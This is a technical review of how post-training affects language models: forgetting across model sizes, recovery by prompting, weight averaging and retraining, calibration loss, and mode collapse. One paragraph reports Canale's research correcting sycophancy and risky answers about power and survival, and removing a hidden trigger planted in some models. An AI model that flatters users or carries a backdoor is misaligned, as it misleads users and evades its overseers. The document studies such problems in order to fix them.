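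Harmon and colleagues write in their discussion of instruction tuning that backward transfer rises with model size, but in their key findings and the caption of the corresponding figure they write that it falls. In the general Qwen2.5 models, it was 10.5%, 11.0%, 8.9% and 8.2% of all questions from the smallest size to the largest, which is mostly a fall. But larger base models also leave fewer wrong answers to fix. As a share of the questions each base model got wrong, the gains rose with size, from about 21% to 27%, 29% and 30%. The two statements can both be right if the rise refers to the questions the base model got wrong and the fall refers to all questions.

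The family comparison is also limited because all four sizes come from one company, and nobody outside it can check whether the post-training was the same at every size. A developer may tune its largest model more carefully because it most wants to sell that one. Large models can also get worse at some tasks after post-training. According to Harmon and colleagues' review of earlier work, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported in 2024 that instruction tuning lowered scores on sentence completion even in its 67-billion-parameter model.

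### A broader definition of forgetting

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, found no consistent effect of size. They define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic change that worsens a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability. They also study a different situation, in which a firm downloads a finished assistant and trains it further for its own field.

Their seven models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had between 4 and 80 billion parameters. The team trained each model on legal or medical data. Instruction tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them from that field, and DPO used 126,000 preference examples, 40% of them from the field. The team then ran tests based on 28 benchmarks and expressed each result as a percentage change from the original assistant.

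The tests fall into three groups, which measure what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. For example, a law firm might ask its assistant to summarize a contract. Asking for the summary in French tests whether the model still has that ability, asking for a short summary can show a change in its default behavior, and asking it to cite the clauses it used tests whether it follows a procedure.

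These tests can detect losses that standard benchmarks miss. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction following, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

Instruction tuning caused much larger losses than DPO, averaging 12.66% compared with less than 3% in an experiment that matched the training conditions. Applying DPO after instruction tuning recovered some of the lost performance. In Llama models, for instance, instruction following was 13.5% below the original after instruction tuning but only 1.7% below it after DPO.

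The effect of size depended on the ability:

- Small and medium models lost more in mathematics, in how fully they covered a question, and in their willingness to attempt tasks with missing details.
- Smaller models also lost more accuracy when citing sources.
- Size made no consistent difference to coding, reasoning, performance in other languages or refusal of unsafe requests.

When size did matter, then, it favoured larger models. Thede and colleagues describe no ability for which larger models were consistently worse.

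This is weak evidence that size has no effect. The seven models come from three families, so each family has only two or three sizes, and the families reacted very differently to the same training. Gemma 3 has no version near 70 billion parameters, so its large losses appear only among the smaller sizes. The largest Qwen model, unlike the others, is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its 80 billion parameters aren't directly comparable with Llama's 70 billion. With so few models, a moderate benefit from size could easily go unnoticed.

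The broader definition also makes the average harder to interpret. After instruction tuning, Gemma's answers became 39.3% less verbose, which counts as a severe loss, though someone who wanted shorter answers would call it an improvement. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the use, but an average over all the changes can't reflect this.

Both teams also tried to reverse forgetting by merging the trained model with the model it started from. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of each parameter:

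$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Earlier work on RLHF had found such averaging helpful. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three 7-billion-parameter models, but it helped only one of them, and only slightly. A merged version of the reasoning model OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the two sets of parameters had moved too far apart to average, or that merging works better with eight or more models than with two.

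Thede and colleagues' merged models did not break down in this way, but whenever they forgot less, they also lost some of what they had learned about law. Giving the original parameters more weight reduced forgetting but made the merged model worse at legal tasks.

### When larger models forgot more

In a widely cited paper, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found instead that forgetting became more severe as models grew from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters.

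They used BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models that had already gone through instruction tuning, and trained each model on five narrow tasks in a row. The tasks were simplifying a text, replying with empathy in a conversation, writing a question that a given text answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing a headline under some constraint. After each task, the team tested the model on general benchmarks that had nothing to do with the training. If $R_0$ is the original score and $R_m$ the score after task $m$, their measure of forgetting is

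$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0},$$

averaged over the benchmarks in a group. On MMLU, this measure doubled from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

However, MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ started at 27.2%, so its score could hardly have fallen much, as Luo and colleagues also point out. All sizes ended close to random guessing, and the largest fell furthest because it had started highest.

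RACE is a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams, also with four options. The reported measure divides the loss by the whole original score, including the 25% that comes from guessing. The table shows the result of dividing the loss by only the part of the original score above 25%. The reported figures are averages over the five tasks, while the last column for each test compares the original score with the final one.

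| BLOOMZ size | MMLU, first → last | Reported loss | Loss above chance | RACE, first → last | Reported loss | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | all | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | all | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | all | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 92% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

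The trend with size disappears on MMLU and reverses on RACE, where the largest model lost about two-thirds of its reading ability above chance and the smallest about four-fifths. Training on five narrow tasks in a row destroyed most of the BLOOMZ models' ability on both tests, whatever their size, so these results don't show that larger models retain knowledge less well.

Having more to lose may also help explain why the largest InstructGPT model had the biggest losses. On SQuADv2, it started 7.5 points ahead of the 6-billion-parameter model, and plain RLHF erased that lead. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the largest model also lost a larger share of its original score.

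Models with higher starting scores don't always forget more. In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest models started with the highest scores but forgot less than the smaller ones. The effect of a high starting score probably depends on what the training does. If training pushes every model down to the same low score, the best model must lose the most, but if it changes only a few answers, a high starting score doesn't make the loss larger, and a larger model may well retain more of its knowledge.

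### Amount and breadth of the training data

Narrow training seems to do more damage, and size seems to offer protection only up to a point. The clearest evidence comes from translation. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models on a few languages and then tested them on translation directions left out of the training. For example, a model might train on translation between English and Czech and between English and German, then be tested on German to Czech. Because the model only translated German into English during training, it may respond in English even when the user asks for Czech.

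When trained on the same data, larger models forgot less. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of M2M-124, a translation-only model, forgot less than the 0.2-billion version, and the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5 forgot less than the 0.5-billion version. Training on 117,000 sentence pairs caused little forgetting in most cases, but training on 54 million caused severe forgetting, and the translation-only models' performance collapsed almost completely in some translation directions.

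The two datasets also differed in quality and in their languages, so Liu and Niehues repeated the test with samples of different sizes from the larger set. Forgetting was slight with 12,000 sentences per language pair, visible with 120,000 and severe with 1.2 million. They conclude that forgetting depends on the size of the model relative to the amount of fine-tuning data.

This makes it harder to tell whether size reduces forgetting in real assistants. If a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same examples, the larger one should forget less. But if the developer gives the larger model ten times as many examples, that advantage could disappear.

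Even among models of the same size, forgetting depends heavily on the training data. Harmon and colleagues tested four reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Forgetting was 7.7% in s1.1, 8.4% in OpenThinker3, 12.6% in the original OpenThinker and 17.7% in a model trained on reasoning about code. The ten-point spread between these training recipes is more than five times the difference between the 3- and 32-billion-parameter models after instruction tuning.

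Harmon and colleagues suggest that a wide mix of subjects explains why the OpenThinker models forgot less than the code model. An experiment by Luo and colleagues supports this. Training on narrow tasks alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU from 34.7% to 26.8%. When the team added 10,000 general instruction examples, the score fell only to 30%.

Thede and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from replacing their legal mixture with a general instruction dataset of the same size. Some abilities suffered less and others more. But half of the legal mixture was already general data, so the experiment compared half-general with fully general data. The first few thousand general examples may well prevent the worst losses, with further ones adding little.

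### Base models and finished assistants

The studies also started from different kinds of model. A base model that never learned to refuse dangerous requests or keep track of instructions over several turns can't forget how. Harmon and colleagues measured what happens when a base model becomes an assistant, and many of the gains came from following the test's instructions better. Thede and colleagues started from finished assistants, which had already made those gains and could only keep or lose them. This difference alone would make the losses in *CapTrack* look worse.

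Earlier instruction tuning can also reduce forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, on the same five tasks. Their starting scores were similar, but Alpaca lost 18.1% on MMLU compared with LLaMA's 34.6%, and 10.3% in reading comprehension compared with 31.7%. Much of LLaMA's loss came with the first task, perhaps because it had to learn to follow instructions at the same time as the task.

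The result was reversed for BLOOM and its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ forgot more, with a reported loss of 26.8% in reading comprehension against 12.0% for BLOOM. But BLOOMZ, like the model that lost more in the earlier comparison, had started with a higher score. It began more than ten points ahead of BLOOM and still finished slightly ahead.

How users specify a translation task can also matter. M2M-124 marks the target language with a special token, whereas Qwen2.5 takes an ordinary instruction, such as to translate into Indonesian. Liu and Niehues trained the smallest Qwen2.5 with each method. Translation from English into Indonesian was missing from the training data, but training with instructions still raised the model's score on an automatic measure of quality from 71.6 to 80.9. Training with tokens raised it only to 72.1.

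### Parameters tuned and parameters in the model

In a well-known result, Kalajdzievski (2024) found that forgetting grows with the number of parameters that training changes. The paper, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, does not test the effect of model size, because Kalajdzievski fine-tuned only the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

He varied the number of trained parameters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $d_2$ rows and $d_1$ columns. LoRA replaces $W$ with

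$$W + \gamma_r BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_1$ columns, $B$ has $d_2$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\gamma_r$ is a scaling factor. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training, so the number of trained parameters is $r(d_1 + d_2)$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank $r$ of 8 gives about 66,000 trained parameters and a rank of 256 gives about 2.1 million. The matrix $W$ has almost 17 million either way.

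Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model predicted the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. Forgetting grew as a power law in both the number of trained parameters and training steps, plus a constant. The constant is needed because even an unchanged model doesn't predict its own choices with certainty.

The experiment doesn't support the idea that a fully trained 70-billion-parameter model will forget more than a fully trained 7-billion-parameter one. More parameters change in the larger model, but it also starts with different knowledge and may need smaller changes to learn the same task. Kalajdzievski avoided comparing models of different sizes because differences in their pretraining could easily have a larger effect than the number of parameters.

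The law implies that tuning fewer parameters reduces forgetting, but a smaller rank did so mainly by reducing learning. Whatever the rank, forgetting rose almost in a straight line as the model got better at the new data. Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off with LoRA in their legal models, and Liu and Niehues found that LoRA did not clearly protect against forgetting in translation.

In another example from Kalajdzievski's work, overall accuracy changed much less than the individual answers did. After 200 training steps on general instructions, the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions dropped only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave a different answer to 32.8% of the questions. Some of those changes were from one wrong answer to another, so not all of them were forgetting. Given these figures, the share of questions that went from right to wrong could be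 as high as about 17%, roughly eight times the drop in accuracy.

### The effort of correction and its cost in ability

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveys how several problems, including the alignment tax, change with model size. Its summary table lists no result in which the tax gets worse as models grow, but it has few entries on the tax. They include the prompting and RLHF experiments at Anthropic described earlier, but not the BLOOMZ results or InstructGPT's scores by size, where the largest model lost the most. The lack of such a result in the table is therefore not evidence that larger models always have a smaller tax.

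Canale proposes three ways to measure the burden of fixing a problem such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A developer could count the failures that a fixed search finds, or measure how much training it takes to bring the failure rate below a target. The third way, and the only one that measures an alignment tax, is to measure how much ability the model loses along the way.

Canale measured how much LoRA training it took to correct three visible problems in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters: sycophancy, false answers, and risky answers to questions about matters such as power and survival. (A further experiment tried to remove a hidden trigger that Canale had planted in some models.) Canale then fitted the training compute needed to a power law in model size, $N^{\alpha}$. An exponent below 1 means the compute grows more slowly than model size.

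For risky answers, the exponent was 0.48, so a model ten times as large would need about three times as much compute. Because each training example takes ten times as much compute to process, the larger model would need only about 30% as many examples. For false answers, the exponent was −0.05, so the compute needed hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to tell whether the true exponent was below 1.

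The result for false answers depends heavily on the models' starting error rates. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers to 53% of the questions and the largest to 12%, while the target for both was 10%. The largest model needed little training partly because it had little to fix. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way, and the advantage of size was no longer certain.

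Canale did not measure how much ability the models lost, but counted a run as successful only if MMLU accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value. The results hint that very small models have trouble staying within that limit. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost ability while its false and risky answers were being corrected, and it met the target within the allowed loss in only one of six runs. The smallest Qwen3 model had similar trouble in a repeat of the experiment.

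This hint fits the losses that Bai and colleagues saw in their small models. But LoRA trained up to 2% of the smallest model's parameters, compared with 0.3% for the 72-billion-parameter model, and this may have contributed to the damage. The two-point limit also makes it hard to compare the larger models, because a 72-billion-parameter model that lost nothing and a 7-billion-parameter model that lost 1.9 points would both have passed.

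## Whether lost abilities are erased or only harder to reach

A better prompt may bring back an ability that post-training has only hidden, but a developer has to teach the model an erased ability again. Counting the questions a model no longer answers correctly can't show which of the two has happened.

### What a recovery can prove

The usual test is to make a small change and see whether the ability returns. Suppose an assistant can no longer translate letters from Welsh. If it translates them correctly once the user adds "You are a professional translator", it still knows Welsh, because that sentence couldn't have taught it the language. But if it first needs training on another 100,000 pairs of Welsh and English sentences, it may have learned Welsh again.

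The test therefore works only when the change supplies much less information than the ability requires. Even then, recovering the ability is evidence that it survived, but failing to recover it may only mean that nobody found the right prompt.

Researchers have tried to restore lost abilities in several ways, which differ a lot in what they give the model. Prompting changes no parameters. Subtracting part of the change made by training uses no new examples, but it moves some parameters back towards their old values. Averaging the trained model with its predecessor mixes in a model that still has the ability. Retraining provides new examples, so it could teach the ability from scratch.

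### A different prompt

In the InstructGPT experiments, putting worked examples in the prompt removed most of the largest PPO-ptx model's loss on DROP. A few solved examples can't teach a model to read, so the ability had probably survived. However, plain RLHF still caused large losses on SQuADv2 even with examples in the prompt.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) credit *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) with the more general finding that a different prompt can restore capabilities lost in fine-tuning. A prompt rarely specifies a task completely, so the model has to infer the task as well as carry it out, and this is the "implicit inference" of the title. Fine-tuning can change which task the model infers without removing its ability to do the original one. Some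 of the translation failures that Liu and Niehues found look like this, since a model that answers in English when asked for Czech may still be able to write Czech.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, make a similar distinction for models that learn one task after another. They propose that drops in performance often reflect a decline in "task alignment" rather than a loss of knowledge. In their experiments with synthetic data, the first few steps of training on a new task could disrupt performance on the old one. Keeping the bottom layers of the network fixed substantially improved performance in four settings. Their proposal is plausible because damage that appears within a few steps is hard to explain as the gradual overwriting of thousands of separate facts.

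### Subtracting part of what training changed

To check what a model still stored after fine-tuning, Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on made-up biographies with sentences such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]". For each kind of question, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. Once the model knew both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

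Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, before declining slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall for both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

The collapse happened because the model learned something general before it learned the individual facts. Suppose Boston is in A's half of the cities and Denver in B's. The quickest way to do better on the new people is to favour cities like Denver for every hometown question, whoever it is about. In a simplified version of the model, each question's internal representation has a part that it shares with all other questions, of strength $\alpha$, and a part of its own. During early fine-tuning, the representation $h_a$ of an old fact then changes at a rate of approximately

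$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B,$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact $a$ is, so all the old facts move together. This common shift makes Denver beat Boston for someone from Boston, but it hardly changes the order of the cities within A's half. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the simplified model still ranked the correct answer first within that half for most of the old facts.

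Recall returned because of normalization, which rescales each internal representation to a fixed length. As the shared part grows, the part that distinguishes one person from another must shrink. This does no harm while the model is only learning which half to favour. Once it has learned the individual new facts, however, the larger shared part obscures them too, so further training shrinks it again.

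To test this explanation in the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how much the model's scores for possible answers had changed, averaged that change over the facts about group A, and subtracted the average from the scores. This removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline, which does look like erasure.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly released language model with about one billion parameters, and tracked its recall of facts it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. One run taught it new facts about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, and another taught it about real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. Recall of the old facts fell in both runs but recovered only in the one with invented people. According to Palit and colleagues, the kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays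 useful and training never reverses it.

Even so, most of the old facts in the product run were still in the model. For each weight matrix, the team removed the strongest direction (the top singular component) of the change made by fine-tuning. This restored most of the old facts that continued training had failed to bring back, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the new facts were partly learned, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model did at the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training.

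This is strong evidence that most of a large drop can be knowledge that is hidden rather than erased. Single measurements of forgetting also look less trustworthy, since the same model can appear to have lost a fact, regained it and lost it again. It is less clear how far the result extends to assistants. Palit and colleagues studied one small language model, taught it facts instead of running RLHF, and chose new answers that the old facts never used, which favours the effect. Post-training also pushes many answers in a common direction, towards the style of an assistant, so a similar shift is plausible there, but nobody has shown how much of the alignment tax it would explain.

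### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested parameter averaging on RLHF itself. They first instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model with 3 billion parameters, then trained it on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, mainly with rejection sampling. In this method, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on those best answers before the next round.

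As the reward rose, scores in translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The team then averaged the RLHF model's parameters with those of the instruction-tuned model it started from. Since this average doesn't include the base model, it can't reverse anything lost in instruction tuning.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping RLHF early, penalizing large changes to the parameters, using LoRA, and training the model to match its earlier outputs. Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging had a better trade-off than nearly all the others. They also tested mixing pretraining text into RLHF, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. Averaging beat this on common-sense questions and translation, but not on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues think mixing in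 pretraining text is less effective because the added text covers only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The effect of averaging differed by layer. When the team averaged the two models in only the lowest third of the network and left the rest as it was after RLHF, both the reward and the test scores went up. They argue that reading a passage and scoring well with a reward model both depend on basic features, such as good representations of words, so the two models' versions of these features can complement each other. They therefore developed a method that chooses a separate mixing weight for the lower, middle and upper layers while holding the average of these weights fixed.

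They applied it to two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, open assistants that other researchers had trained with DPO. The win rate in the table is the share of a model's answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% → 9.32% | 37.47 → 38.93 | 66.34 → 66.55 | 36.55 → 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.15 → 42.45 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

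All the scores improved, but most only slightly. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before DPO, so it's unclear how much of any original loss the method recovered. It also can't show whether model size matters, because the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models come from different families and were trained differently.

Lin and colleagues recommend combining the RLHF model with the earlier model and giving the RLHF model an average weight of 0.2. Taken literally, this means 80% of the combined model comes from the earlier one, yet the win rates did not fall. If that is right, RLHF changed the parameters much more than was needed to achieve the reward.

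However, averaging is poor evidence that an ability survived inside the RLHF model. The earlier model still has the ability, so giving that model all the weight would restore it completely even if RLHF had erased it. The experiment does show that one set of parameters can keep most of the reward and more of the old abilities than the RLHF model kept. The loss was therefore partly avoidable, whether or not it was permanent. This doesn't hold everywhere, since merging hardly helped the reasoning models that Harmon and colleagues tried.

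### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model can keep its accuracy in post-training and still lose its calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured this loss at several model sizes and reversed some of it by averaging.

Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, the error is

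$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the average confidence. For example, a model that is 90% confident in all its answers and gets 60% of them right has an error of 0.30.

The table shows MMLU-Pro results for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The last column adds the assistant's accuracy to its calibration error. For a model that is overconfident throughout, this sum equals its average confidence.

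| Model | Accuracy, base → assistant | Calibration error, base → assistant | Approximate confidence of assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 | 80% |
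| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 | 88% |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, but calibration became far worse in every model. Size gives no clear protection against overconfidence. In the Gemma family, the larger assistants have smaller calibration errors, but those with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters are about equally confident. The largest has the smallest error because it is right more often. In the Qwen family, confidence rises with size, and the smallest model has the smallest error.

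Hu and colleagues averaged each assistant with its base model, mostly along an arc instead of a straight line. Straight-line averages worked about as well. The next table shows the effect of giving the base model a weight of only 10%. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

| Model | Calibration error | MMLU-Pro accuracy | IFEval |
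|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 → 0.53 | 29.8% → 28.5% | 70.4% → 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.53 → 0.43 | 39.8% → 41.4% | 77.1% → 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.48 → 0.34 | 47.8% → 49.8% | 80.6% → 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.33 → 0.17 | 28.1% → 29.1% | 41.2% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.47 → 0.27 | 32.8% → 37.8% | 58.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 → 0.28 | 43.1% → 45.0% | 71.4% → 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 → 0.06 | 37.7% → 37.7% | 73.0% → 39.2% |

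Calibration improved in every model, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro usually held or rose. Hu and colleagues correctly call such averages better than the assistant in accuracy and calibration. But the Llama model lost almost half its instruction-following score while regaining nearly all its calibration. The two larger Gemma models had a much better trade-off between calibration and instruction following.

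Mixing in the base model also reduced safety. On a test of toxic language, where higher scores are safer, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma assistant scored 86.4 and its base model 43.2. Mixing 10% of the base model into the assistant lowered its score to 58.2. Some benefits of post-training thus seem at least as fragile as the abilities it weakens.

Hu and colleagues also report that averaging helps larger models more. On MMLU-Pro, the best average beat the Gemma assistant by less than one point at 4 billion parameters and by more than four at 12 and 27 billion. Roughly half of the gain in the two larger models only restored accuracy they had lost in post-training. The pattern is weaker in Qwen, where the gain was about 1.3 points in the smallest model, 5.1 in the middle one and 2.8 in the largest. The evidence that losses from post-training are easier to undo in larger models therefore comes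 mainly from Gemma.

As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, what was recovered came from the old model. Temperature scaling would be a cleaner test of whether an assistant still holds the information needed for good calibration. It divides all the scores behind a model's probabilities by one number, which makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. Hu and colleagues set it aside because it needs labelled questions for each task and can't improve accuracy. But if dividing by a single number made an assistant's confidence accurate again, the information about which answers were doubtful must have survived.

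### Retraining a model that had stopped taking the other side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately damaged an ability and then tried to restore it. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. Each question has two possible answers, which express opposite sides of one of six cultural values (attitude to uncertainty, in the trip example). They trained 12 copies of Llama 3.1, one towards each side of each value, and tested them on questions left out of the training.

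The study measured each model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the side a model takes when the prompt expresses no preference. Steerability is whether it takes the side it is told to take. Recognition is whether it can pick out the answer that expresses a side described in the prompt. A question counts towards steerability or recognition only if the model succeeds for both sides, so random guessing would score about 25% and a model that always gives the same answer would score zero.

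| Measure | Original model | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The first figure is 50% by construction, because half the models trained towards each side.)

A strong default isn't damage in itself, and a developer may want one. Losing steerability is more clearly damage, because a user who says she likes to travel without a schedule, and asks for advice to suit, would still get the detailed plan. Dierking and colleagues call the change in the default "default collapse" and distinguish it from the loss of steerability because a model could in principle have one problem without the other.

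Dierking and colleagues found similar losses with SFT in a Gemma model and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the damage depended on the strength of the KL penalty. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with a penalty coefficient of 2 but fell below 25% with a coefficient of 0.05. (They use β for the inverse of this coefficient, so a large β means a weak penalty.) They tested only one model from each family, so it is unclear whether a larger model would keep more of its steerability.

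Dierking and colleagues suggest that steering mostly fails when the model can't tell which answer fits the requested side. The score of 11% makes this doubtful, because it is lower than a model would get by guessing. The score is most likely this low because the models often chose the trained answer whatever the question was, even when asked which answer expressed the opposite view. That could be a failure to understand, but it could equally be a habit strong enough to override what the model understands.

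The same models did much better when Dierking and colleagues told them to take the opposing side in their own words instead of choosing between two options. An AI judge rated their answers 5.12 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. The original model averaged 6.28. So one-sided training weakened this ability, but models that almost never picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it.

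The team retrained the damaged Llama models only to recognize which answer expressed which side. The new data contained no instructions to adopt a view. Steerability rose above 90% after a small number of updates, and the models mostly kept the default views from their earlier training. In one of the 12 models, however, the share of questions answered with the trained side by default fell to 35%.

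This repair is useful, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than recovery by prompting would be. The recognition questions and the steering instructions had almost the same wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may be transfer between closely related tasks. Recognition also finished at 94%, well above the original 76%, so the models must have learned something new, and the same retraining could have rebuilt part of what the earlier training had removed. The full retraining used twice as many updates as the training that caused the damage, although most of the recovery came early.

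How quickly a damaged model relearns an ability could settle whether the ability was erased, if there were a baseline for comparison. Psychologists have long known that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time, and Palit and colleagues note that early neural networks did too. One could retrain the damaged model alongside a model that never had the ability and count the examples each one needs. If the damaged model needs far fewer, it must have kept some trace of the ability. No such comparison is needed for the free-text answers, because the damaged models wrote them before any retraining.

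## How much diversity is lost, at which training stage and at which model sizes

An assistant that suggests "Luna" for nearly every kitten may still be able to generate thirty other good names. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models could still produce arguments for views they almost never chose. To measure how much variety post-training removed, researchers need many answers to the same prompt from both the assistant and its base model.

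### A favourite random number

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), was an early and influential report of mode collapse. It examined text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 also answered the question "are bugs real?" in nearly the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer.

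Training appears to have done more than sharpen davinci's existing preferences. A higher sampling temperature flattens all the probabilities, so it should have reversed simple sharpening, but at a temperature of 1.4 the replies about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense. The model could still produce varied numbers, at least in one setting. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter that prints a random number, its choices were more even than davinci's.

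janus also saw stock endings in a kind of story that OpenAI's training data probably didn't contain. Dierking and colleagues found the same kind of spread in a controlled experiment. They left every question about work and family out of the training, yet the models' default views shifted about as strongly on those topics as on the ones they had trained on.

In the essay's original title, janus blamed RLHF. According to a later correction, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning for this model instead of RLHF, training it on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labelers had given the top rating.

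*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model no longer showed the preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than the RLHF model's. One proposed reason is that RLHF uses a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. Commenters added that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both came from the base model code-davinci-002, so janus had compared text-davinci-002 with the wrong base model.

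These tests are good evidence that mode collapse doesn't require RLHF. They are much weaker evidence that RLHF preserves variety, because they mostly measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. One commenter recalled an RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model may spread its probability over many tokens at each step and still end every story the same way.

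### Comparing whole answers

Suppose three people ask an assistant to suggest a day out, and it replies "visit the castle", "visit the castle" and "go swimming".

The simplest measure counts distinct word sequences. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) divides the number of distinct sequences by the total number, for sequences of one, two and three words, and averages the results. The three replies contain five distinct words out of eight (0.63), three distinct word pairs out of five (0.60) and one distinct triple out of two (0.50), so the average is about 0.58.

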